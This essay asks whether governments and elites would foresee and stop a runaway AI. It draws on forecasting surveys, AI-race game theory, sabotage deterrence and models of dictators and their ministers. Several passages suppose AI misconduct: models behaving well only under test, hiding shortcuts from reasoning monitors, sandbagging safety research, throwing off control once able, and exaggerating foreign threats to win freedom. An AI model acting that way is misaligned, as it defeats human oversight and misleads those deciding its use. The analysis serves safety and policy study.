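A ruler can avoid this problem by refusing to let the system be built. She doesn't need to know how she would lose to it, only that she probably would. So Vinge's point is an argument against relying on containment, and on its own it gives no reason to think that elites can't prevent a runaway AI. It also assumes that the machine would be working against them. Deep Blue tried to beat Kasparov because engineers had built it to win at chess, but that doesn't show that a superintelligence would have a comparable goal.

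People can sometimes trust a result that they can't follow. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of computer code. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans, but independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed the next day that every step was valid. They could do this because mathematics has exact rules for what counts as a valid step, and the hypothesis itself is stated exactly. Nobody has yet defined "people will still be able to correct this system" that exactly, let alone written a program that checks it.

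### Control comes early and knowledge comes late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem with a government waiting until it knows more in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know which changes they will want. By the time its harms are clear, firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around it, and change is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

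Cars are a simple example. In 1900 a city could easily have kept them out, but few people could have foreseen the traffic deaths, smog or long commutes. Fifty years later people knew about the deaths, but millions lived in suburbs they could not leave without a car.

The period in which governments can easily restrict AI may be short. Murphy and colleagues estimate that Americans used generative AI in about 4% of their working hours in late 2024, and the median expert forecast was 18% by 2030. The median forecast for adults turning to AI every day for company or emotional support was 15% by then, up from 6%. If those forecasts are right, a government that waits until 2030 for better evidence will have to take the technology away from far more employers, and from voters who have grown fond of it.

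The dilemma is in one respect milder here than it was with cars, because people described the danger long before anyone could build the technology. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Today's officials have heard of the danger, but they don't know whether it is real or which systems would cause it.

Collingridge also advised people who can't predict what will happen to favour choices they could easily reverse, and to avoid depending on any one technology. For example, a hospital could keep enough trained staff to work for a week without AI, and a government could require power companies to do the same. Such precautions require no forecast, and they make it easier to switch off an AI while that is still possible. They would help most with a gradual hand-over, and less against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

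### Missing and ambiguous signs

Elites might still manage with poor forecasts if the signs of danger were clear. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

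Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the experiment to explain what a fire alarm is for. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, which usually turns out to be false. But once the alarm rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that nothing would serve this purpose for AGI. He added that important inventions often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to most of the scientists in the field. Readers discussed this line in a MetaFilter thread of the same title (2017), where one objected that AI had the opposite problem, having been ten years away for as long as he could remember. Both points are fair, and together they make an official's job difficult, since decades of false alarms are a good reason to ignore the next one.

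A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much nearer than it looked. In the summer of 2026, Claude made progress on a related question about prime numbers. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was impressed, but he saw "no pathway for any of these approaches" to prove the hypothesis itself, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. He may well have been right about those approaches. Terence Tao, another leading mathematician, speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050, but it came in November 2026.

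Yudkowsky then wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams gives that reading and a calmer one, that an AI could be brilliant at mathematics and programming and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both readings are reasonable. So even a sign that some people had chosen beforehand didn't work as a warning, because others had never agreed on what it would mean.

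Unlike students in a smoky room, rulers can pay people to look for smoke, and they can agree in advance to stop if an AI passes a particular test. But it is hard to choose the test. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, asked experts and superforecasters which results would make them expect AI progress to become three times faster. Success at day-long research tasks would hardly change their forecasts, since many already expected it by 2027. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would still put the chance of a threefold acceleration at only 20.5%, and the median superforecaster at 18%. By the time AI passes a test, people may already expect it to.

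*Elites and AI* quotes a forecast by Wei Dai, which assumes a fairly hopeful case where AI improves steadily, methods of control seem to improve with it, and nobody builds a dangerous system on purpose. Even then, he thinks some AI will sooner or later become intelligent enough to "throw off its shackles". Elites may notice shortly before and scramble to slow AI down and fund research on control, but he expects this to be too late to make much difference.

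Dai's argument doesn't show sleepwalk bias, since he expects people to recognize the danger. His forecast depends on how long before the critical step they do so, which he doesn't estimate. This is his main disagreement with Christiano, who expected serious observers to understand the situation well in advance. But Dai also makes the important supposition that control appears to be improving. Officials in his scenario would see fewer accidents and better test results each year, as they would if the problem were being solved.

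### Hidden signs

A model can also seem better behaved than it is. The International AI Safety Report found that models often recognise when they are being tested, so a model could behave well only during tests. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, partly to catch it taking shortcuts. But if they penalise it for those shortcuts, they may only teach it to stop mentioning them, much as in Carlsmith's example of lying.

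Suppose that a model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. After the penalty, it takes 120 and mentions 30, so the number it hides rises from 10 to 90. Anyone who counts only the mentioned shortcuts will see a two-thirds drop and think the training worked, even though the model is taking more shortcuts than before.

Research meant to make AI safe could go wrong in a similar way if AI does much of it. A model might do worse work on safety research than on other research and give no sign of this. Its makers would see slow progress and might conclude that the problem was hard. To find the real cause, they could give the model matched tasks, describe half of them as safety research, and compare the results.

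A head of government can't make such comparisons herself. She sees a summary of the results, and if it counted only the shortcuts described in a model's output, it would falsely reassure her.

### What a test result is worth

Even an honest test can leave a leader unsure what to do. Suppose that 10% of new systems are dangerous. A test flags 80% of the dangerous ones, and also flags 20% of the safe ones by mistake. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so the test flags 80 dangerous systems and 180 safe ones. The chance that a flagged system is dangerous is

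80 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

Most flags are false alarms, although the test is right four times out of five. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the system, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 64 ÷ (64 + 36) = 64%. If the first test instead comes back clean, the chance falls to 20 ÷ (20 + 720), or just under 3%.

A leader who acts only when danger is more likely than not will ignore the first flag. This is understandable, since more than two thirds of systems with one flag are safe. But 50% is an odd threshold when the danger is losing power for good. The secure president in the earlier example should refuse any risk above about 9%. She should turn down an untested system, which has a 10% chance of being dangerous, but could accept one after a single clean result. The person with little to lose, who should accept a risk of up to 82%, would carry on even after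 two flags.

The second flag adds this much evidence only if the tests' errors are independent. If both tests look for the same behaviour in the same way, the second may just repeat the first, leaving the chance at 31%. Real tests probably fall between these two cases. A leader could easily hear that five teams had examined a system and not know that all five had used similar methods.

### What follows from ignorance

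None of this shows that elites will fail. People often forbid things they don't understand. A customs officer can turn away an unfamiliar plant without knowing which pest it carries, and a drug regulator can refuse a medicine because its maker hasn't shown it is safe. Similarly, a government could ban any system more capable than today's until somebody shows that people can control it. It wouldn't have to predict how the system would misbehave.

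Ignorance also weakens confident forecasts of disaster. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), who leads the research group AI Impacts, lists gaps in the usual argument that AI will lead to disaster. She points out that useful AI need not pursue a goal everywhere and by any means. A system might plan cleverly to make money for a supermarket without looking for unusual ways to gain power. She also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be catastrophic. People's values differ too, and nobody knows how closely an AI's values must match human ones to avoid catastrophe. She suggests AI might learn values about as well as it had learned to draw convincing human faces from examples.

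These gaps are real, though Grace herself says it may be possible to fill them. Her list is a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of disaster, but the danger may still be worth taking seriously.

Most experts are far from certain of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters who have underestimated AI progress may be wrongly leaning towards the slow case.

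Being unsure of a risk doesn't make it small. A minister who thinks a system's chance of causing disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should treat it as 10%. Whether she then stops the system depends on what she does when in doubt. Suppose a system gets one flag and one clean result on the two independent tests described above, which puts its chance of danger back at 10%. A leader who lets systems go ahead unless the chance is above 50% will release it, but one who stops them unless the chance is below 5% will not.

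| Rule | Systems released | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on unless danger is above 50% | 900 | 36 | 36 |
| Stop unless danger is below 5% | 580 | 4 | 324 |

Both leaders have the same tests and know equally little. The cautious one releases a ninth as many dangerous systems as the other, but she also holds back nine times as many safe ones. If a single dangerous system is enough to end human control, even four are far too many, and she would need better tests or much stricter limits.

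Her rule also relies on knowing how good her tests are. Suppose that dangerous systems learn to behave well during testing, so that the tests flag only 20% of them, the same as for safe systems. The results then provide no information about which systems are dangerous. If she knows this, she will release nothing. If she still believes the old error rates, she will release 640 systems, 64 of them dangerous, and think each has a less than 1% chance of being dangerous. A hidden fault in the tests can therefore do more harm than an ordinary poor forecast, because a cautious ruler can allow for what she knows she can't predict, but not for a fault she doesn't know about.

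Governments have mostly let AI companies proceed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave it an even chance of happening by 2030. Experts who expected a later date argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product and leave its release to the company. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release because the models were already out, but it shows that a government can restrict an AI within days of its release.

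A rule of stopping when in doubt would make up for much poor foresight, and elites could adopt one without settling the disputes among forecasters. But they would have to accept losing safe systems too. In the example, the cautious leader can't point to the disasters she has prevented. She gives up 324 safe systems, with whatever medicines, profits and weapons they would have brought, while her less cautious rival gets nearly all of them.

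## The case that they would see the danger and go on

Caution may not make a leader safer, because a careless rival can still expose her country to a runaway AI. Some people therefore expect elites to go ahead with dangerous systems even if they fully understand the danger.

The economist James Miller made two arguments of this kind in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012), and *Elites and AI* quotes both. In the first, the American and Chinese militaries each want a superhuman AI and must choose whether to build it slowly or quickly. Going slowly makes the AI less likely to destroy humanity, but the first country with an obedient AI would control everything and could immediately shut down its rival's project. If the Americans expect China to go slowly, they may hurry because a much better chance of winning seems worth some extra risk of ruin. If they expect China to hurry, they may hurry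 to avoid losing. Chinese generals can reason the same way, so both sides hurry even if both badly want an agreement to slow down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by hurrying whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither hurried.

### A bet on the end of the world

Miller's second argument is that an AI project could attract more investors if its failure would destroy the world than if it would only lose their money. He imagines a racehorse called Recursive Darkness, whose odds look too poor to justify a bet. Say a $100 bet returns $500 if she wins, and she wins one time in ten. The bettor gets back $50 on average. Then he reads in the small print that the world will end if she loses. Now he should bet everything he has, because if she loses, he would have no use for the money anyway.

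Unlike the bettor, investors could prevent the disaster by refusing to pay for the project. Muehlhauser raised this objection with Miller in MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013). Miller replied that a selfish investor considers how much his own money changes the chance that mankind is destroyed, not how high that chance is. His money hardly changes it, Miller argued, since somebody else will probably replace him and another company will probably try if this one doesn't. If his investment raises the chance of ruin from 10% to 10.001%, he bears nearly all of the risk whether or not he invests, and may as well share in the profits.

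This argument is convincing for a small shareholder, but less so for most elites, who have more influence. A president who can close a laboratory might cut the chance of ruin from 10% to 5%, a large benefit to weigh against the gains she would give up. She is in the small shareholder's position only if she believes someone abroad will build the dangerous AI anyway.

Another economist, Robin Hanson, criticised the chapter in which Miller made the argument, *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*. He thought it extreme to assume that a single firm would build the whole system and remake the world overnight. He expected many firms, each gradually improving a small part of the product. Miller told MIRI that the history of technology supports Hanson, and that his own analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks a sudden explosion of intelligence unlikely enough, but he still thought there was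 a significant chance of one. The industry that has since developed fits neither picture very well, because several companies compete, as Hanson expected, but each builds a whole model.

### A game for two countries

Some invented numbers show when Miller's first argument holds. Two countries each decide whether to build a superintelligence. To a country's leaders, sole control of the world is worth 100, sharing control with the rival is worth 50, and defeat is worth 0. Building ends in a runaway AI with probability r, and that is worth 0 to both sides. If both build and the winner keeps control of its AI, each has an even chance of being the winner. A leader can then expect:

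| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| She holds back | 50 | 0 |
| She builds | 100(1 − r) | 50(1 − r) |

If the rival builds, she should build too, since even a small chance of winning is better than certain defeat. If the rival holds back, she should build only if 100(1 − r) is more than 50, which means r is below 0.5.

When r is 0.2 and the rival holds back, building is worth 80 and holding back is worth 50. If the rival builds, building is worth 40 and holding back is worth 0. Both countries therefore build and expect 40 each, although they would each have had 50 if both had held back. This is Miller's prisoner's dilemma. The loss from racing is small at low risk (5 points each when r is 0.1) and grows as r approaches a half.

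When r is 0.6, building alone is worth only 40, so a leader who trusts her rival to hold back should hold back as well. Mutual restraint is now stable. But a race is stable too, because a leader who expects her rival to build still prefers 20 to nothing. The prisoner's dilemma has become a game of trust, and some algebra gives the amount of trust she needs. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, she should hold back when

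p > (1 − r) ÷ r.

At r = 0.6 she needs to be about 67% sure of her rival, and at r = 0.8 only 25% sure.

So far, a runaway AI has counted as no worse for the leader than defeat. But when the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the Manhattan Project, considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. If a runaway AI is worth −100 to a leader, she should build alone only if r is below 25%, and if it is worth −1,000, only if r is below about 4.5%. Not every leader will feel as Compton did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contrasts his limit on the risk, about three in a million, with the double-digit percentage chance of losing control that leaders might accept today to avoid losing to a rival.

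One country may also be ahead of another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading country and a lagging one, and assumes that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both stop. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. Under some conditions, the leading country stops and the lagging one carries on because it sees a chance to overtake.

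Fear of ruin can also stop deterring leaders once a race has begun. Suppose a runaway AI costs each country D, and the rival is certain to build. A leader can expect −rD if she holds back and 50(1 − r) − rD if she builds. Building is better by 50(1 − r), however large D is, so she should build. Her position is like that of Miller's investor, but at the scale of a country. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) derives a similar result for a race that unfolds over time. It concludes that making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter the racers, and that a smaller disaster along the way wouldn't either, since the winner's prize would be as big as before.

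The cost of ruin cancels out only if her decision leaves the chance of ruin unchanged. A second builder could easily raise it by making both sides careless. Let r be 0.2 with one builder and 0.6 with two, and let defeat by the rival leave a leader with 40, because she might keep her house and perhaps a local office. The table becomes:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| She holds back | 50 | 32 |
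| She builds | 80 | 28 |

The 32 comes from an 80% chance of being left with 40. The 28 comes from a 40% chance that the winner keeps control, multiplied by 70, the average of the payoffs for winning and losing. Now each leader wants to build if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other builds, so neither mutual restraint nor a race is stable. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each leader gains by convincing the other that she can't turn back, for example by signing contracts too expensive to cancel. If both do this, they end up in the worst square of the table.

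In all these games the leaders want to keep their power, which leads them to build in some cases and stop in others. With the payoffs in the first table, a leader who thinks r is 0.4 should build, while one who thinks it is 0.6 should stop if she trusts her rival. Leaders know r less well than anything else in the table. They can count a rival's chips and guess at the value of winning, but the experts they consult disagree widely about the danger, and tests may miss it. So whether a leader's desire to keep power leads her to stop depends partly on how well she foresees the danger, and if she underestimates r, she may build even though she wants to survive.

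### What rivals know about each other

Rivals may also misjudge how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines the effect of this with a model in which several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working one. The number e measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

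In one case, everybody knows how capable every team is, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team would have to cut its own to just below s − Δ to overtake, and its expected payoff would also be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if its lead is big enough. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and half the enmity, the chance is 40%.

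The formulas in the paper give these overall chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

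All three races become more dangerous when teams know where they stand. Teams that don't know all choose the same level of safety. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own strength or knowing everyone's. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters.

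The result is about knowing who is ahead. Every team in the model already knows exactly how much danger it is accepting, so the result is no reason to keep leaders ignorant of it. It does suggest that a spy may do harm by reporting, even truthfully, that the other side is nearly level.

But each team in this model chooses its precautions once and can't react to the others. When rivals can watch each other and respond, openness can make them safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. At low risk, each firm continues whatever the other does. At high risk, each wants to stop only if the other does, much as in the game of trust. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the danger passes a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, because a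 firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues unaware.

The firms also need to trust each other to be rational. If each thinks its rival is too likely never to stop, neither stops and both are ruined. When trust is moderate, even openness has a drawback, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for firms that can pause and start again while safety research catches up. At low risk they only race, at moderate risk they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk racing is no longer stable, whereas in the first game above it remained stable however high the risk. The results differ because the danger here comes from the most advanced system, so a leading firm that pauses reduces the danger by itself,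 at least until its rival catches up. Secrecy weakens this restraint, because a firm that can hide its best models for longer can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic described their position as a game of trust. Both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, as Fudenberg and Koh report. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

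Real people may race for reasons that none of these models include. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players' choices depended on their opponent's behaviour, their own early choices and fear of falling behind, not just their appetite for risk. The players risked only their own payoffs, and heads of government have advisers and more time, but fear of falling behind probably affects leaders too.

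### Is the prize worth having?

The case for racing assumes that a superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that these same assumptions make a race self-defeating. Rivals would see the project, which would be too large to hide easily, as a threat to their survival, and might attack the data centres or steal the work. An AI that could beat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead before anyone could copy or attack it, leaving its makers very little time to work out how to control it.

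They also argue that a country could win the race and still lose its system of government. A superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give enormous power at home to whoever controls it, who might be a company, a project manager or part of the security services, and would make a coup much easier. If a president who wants to stay in charge has only a 60% chance of controlling the AI her country builds, and gets nothing otherwise, building alone is worth 60(1 − r) to her. That is better than 50 only if r is below about 17%.

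Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a game of trust. Inspections could provide that trust without being perfect, because each side would want to keep the agreement as long as it thought the other was probably keeping it too. The more dangerous a race looks, the less certain each side needs to be, as in the formula for p above. Arms inspections often fail because they reveal too many military secrets, but Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary business. They admit that this would change if training could be spread over many sites or needed much less computing power. That may be a serious weakness in their argument, because algorithms are improving quickly.

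They also go too far in claiming that any non-negligible chance of these disasters would make both countries prefer restraint. In the first game, a lone builder facing a 10% risk still expects 90, against 50 for holding back. Their claim is much more plausible for governments that want safety and have little interest in conquest, which is how they assume states behave. If sole control is worth only 55, a lone builder should stop once r exceeds about 9%, the same limit as the secure president's in the earlier example. President Trump seems to value sole control at more than 55. In September 2026 he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

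Even a government that cares only about safety may build a superintelligence if it distrusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the American government regards defeat by China and a runaway AI as equally bad, it should build one.

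But the 20% may depend on what the United States does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so an American programme meant to beat China could turn China into a competitor. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States still has a chance to avoid provoking a race, and the cooperation that Hinton expects would be easier to start now than later.

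### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and colleagues including Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, propose a way to stop a race that doesn't require countries to trust each other much. They expect that if a country tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that the threat of sabotage can deter countries from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

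*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains why the threat is credible. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, security at most laboratories is poor, and blocking a few shipments could delay the best chips for months. States would escalate in steps, so that a builder could back down before anyone resorted to the most severe attacks. They would have the clearest reason to attack a project in which AI systems design their own successors with hardly any human oversight, since it could produce either a huge lead or a runaway AI.

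This plan is attractive because it relies on a motive that rulers certainly have. A president who trusts her engineers and refuses to believe that their AI could escape will still want to stop her rival from getting an obedient superintelligence, and her rival will want to stop her. If both succeed, neither builds one, even if neither has ever worried about a runaway AI.

However, a threat of sabotage deters a builder only if being sabotaged would leave her worse off than giving up. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, object that a country which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. The first game shows why this would weaken the threat. With r at 0.2, a lone builder expects 80. Let k be the chance that her rival wrecks the project in time.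 If sabotage puts both countries back to 50, she expects 50k + 80(1 − k), which is more than 50 unless sabotage is certain to work, so she might as well try. If she also loses 10 when the project is wrecked, she should hold back when k is above 75%, and if she loses 30, when k is above 50%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to build. Protecting the project would take money and time away from research. The builder might choose safer methods to avoid an attack, and its rivals would learn its intentions from its efforts to protect itself. These benefits are real, but they slow a race more than they prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope to gain some years in which countries could agree on inspections.

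Rivals must also notice the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* suggests that AI systems designing their successors could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that countries could agree on an earlier trigger. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments have enough foresight to consider steps as drastic as sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and cyberwarfare units need little encouragement to prepare attacks on a rival's technology. That is probably true, but a president would still have to decide whether to use those attacks, based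 on much the same uncertain evidence as before.

Rehman and colleagues also fear that a country might attack too early because of poor intelligence and start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race itself and think agreed warnings would reduce it. They may be right if everyone follows the agreed steps. But if governments come to see sabotage as normal, they may do it more often.

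### When many can act alone

Trust and deterrence are easier to establish between two countries than among many. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at AGI. Most of these projects probably never had the means to build it, but falling costs could bring more of them into the race. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the one who thinks it safest decides for all. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse that Carlsmith describes, but it can arise without a prize or rivalry, even among people who want only the common good.

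Suppose the true r is 0.6, so that in the first game every government should hold back if it trusts the others. Each government estimates r independently, and its estimate is right on average but has a typical error of 0.1 (one standard deviation of a bell curve). A government builds if its estimate is below 0.5, which has about a 16% chance of happening. The chance that at least one government builds is 29% with two governments, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. Once one builds, the others have a reason to build too.

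They could avoid most of this by pooling their judgement. If five governments agreed that nobody would build unless at least three of them thought it safe, the chance of going ahead would fall from 58% to about 3%. The protection would be weaker if they all relied on the same flawed test. Governments would also have to adopt the rule voluntarily, because nobody can impose it on them the way a country can impose it on its own companies.

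Sabotage gives each government a kind of veto, which would hold back the optimists. But each government can act alone, so if any of five can wreck a project, the most frightened one decides whether to attack, and it may be wrong about the project.

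## Whether rulers would see AI as a rival or as a tool

A government that would sabotage a foreign AI project may badly want the same AI for itself. The everyday argument that those in power will prevent a runaway AI assumes that rulers will see a very capable AI as a rival. Critics of the argument expect rulers to see it more as a good minister or a strong army, which makes them more powerful as long as it obeys. By the time it stops obeying, they may be unable to remove it.

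A ruler who needs an AI that could replace her faces a problem rulers have always had with human servants. Political scientists and economists have modelled how rulers deal with it, though their models aren't about AI.

### Able ministers

Dictators often surround themselves with mediocre people. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, attribute this to the danger of treason. An able minister can tell a serious plot from a hopeless one. The ruler needs that skill, but it also lets the minister see when he would gain by changing sides.

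Suppose, with invented figures, that one plot in five would succeed if the minister joined it. He gains 10 by joining a successful plot, loses 10 by joining a failed one, and gets 0 by staying loyal. A minister who can't tell which plots would succeed expects to lose 6 by joining one, so he stays loyal, while a minister who can tell joins a promising plot and gains 10. Threats hardly deter the able minister, because he betrays the ruler only when he expects her to fall, and she can't punish him if she does. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers accept less able ministers to get loyal ones, especially if the rulers are weak. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two called this a "toy model", useful for illustrating an idea but not for precise forecasts.

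The minister in this model helps somebody else's plot. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a newer model in which the minister may take the throne himself. In that model, a ruler goes without a deputy if he would probably lose a struggle with one, or if his position is so lucrative that any deputy would be tempted to seize it. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years, had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers choose a deputy of middling ability. Only an exceptionally able ruler, such as Kemal Atatürk in Turkey, can risk appointing an exceptionally able deputy.

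If rulers saw AI as a rival, the everyday argument that they would prevent a runaway AI would look strong. A superintelligence would be better than any minister at judging whether a takeover would work, and it could behave well until it expected one to succeed. Even a ruler as able as Atatürk could not safely employ it, so a ruler should choose a less capable AI or none.

But the same fear can make AI attractive. A ruler who is afraid to appoint an able general could use an able AI instead, which has no clan or regiment behind it. Kulveit and colleagues list this among the reasons for governments to adopt AI. Unlike officials, AI systems don't build their own followings, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction, if somebody has succeeded in controlling them. A dictator's distrust of people could therefore lead her to depend on AI sooner than a more trusting ruler would.

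### How strong to make the guard

Armies raise the same problem more acutely, since an army that can defeat the ruler's enemies can usually defeat the ruler. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). The paper argues, however, that the usual account of the problem is incomplete, because a general who seizes power also inherits the enemy he was hired to fight.

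In their model, a ruler picks a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. His strength is his ability multiplied by these resources, and the strength of the ruler's own guard is 1. His chance of winning a fight is his strength divided by the combined strength of the two sides. Let G be his chance of beating the guard and E his chance of beating the foreign enemy. Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, serving the ruler is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

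b × E ≥ G × E − c.

A strong enemy makes E small, which reduces what the general can expect from either loyalty or a coup but does not reduce the cost of a coup. So a serious foreign threat keeps him loyal. For example, McMahon and Slantchev's graphs use b = 0.25, c = 0.3, and a general 16 times as able as the ruler. With these values, a general of strength 4 who faces an enemy of strength 2 gets about 0.17 from loyalty and 0.23 from a coup, so he rebels. If the enemy's strength is 4, he gets 0.125 from loyalty and 0.1 from a coup, so he stays loyal.

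A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always avoid a coup. She hires the most capable general she can find, preferably from a group that already does well under her rule, and gives him only as many troops as is safe. This contradicts Egorov and Sonin. McMahon and Slantchev argue that ability costs the ruler nothing and troops are expensive, so she does better with a talented general and a small army than with a dull general who wastes a large one.

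As evidence, they traced 27 of Saddam Hussein's senior commanders after Iraq's war with Iran ended in 1988. If rulers tolerated able officers only in an emergency, he would have removed these men after the war. But 11 kept their posts and eight were promoted. Two died, two retired, and the fate of four is unknown. This evidence covers one dictator over a few years, so it doesn't refute Egorov and Sonin, but it shows that even a very suspicious ruler may keep able servants close.

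The ruler gets into trouble when the general knows more about the enemy than she does. Suppose that she can safely give him a strength of 3 whichever enemy she faces, or gamble on a strength of 4. Her chances of keeping power are then:

| | Enemy of strength 2 | Enemy of strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| General of strength 3 | 60% (he stays loyal) | 43% (he stays loyal) |
| General of strength 4 | 2% (he rebels) | 50% (he stays loyal) |

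The 2% is so low because the general wins four such coups in five, and if he loses, the ruler has to face the enemy without him. Leaving aside the cost of the troops, she should choose the stronger general only if she is at least about 89% sure that the enemy is the strong one.

### When the servant is an AI

The guardianship model suggests that a ruler would use the best AI available but restrict its access to computers, money and weapons. She would see it as both a tool and a possible rival. This is encouraging because she could limit the danger without having to give up AI or know exactly how it might act against her.

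It also suggests that a ruler who fears a foreign rival should restrict her AI more than she is tempted to. In the example, even an 80% chance that the enemy is strong doesn't justify choosing the stronger general. But governments in a race may ask AI to estimate how far ahead their rivals are. If that AI wanted more freedom, it could exaggerate the threat, and a ruler who believed it would give it the extra strength in exactly the case where it would gain from a coup.

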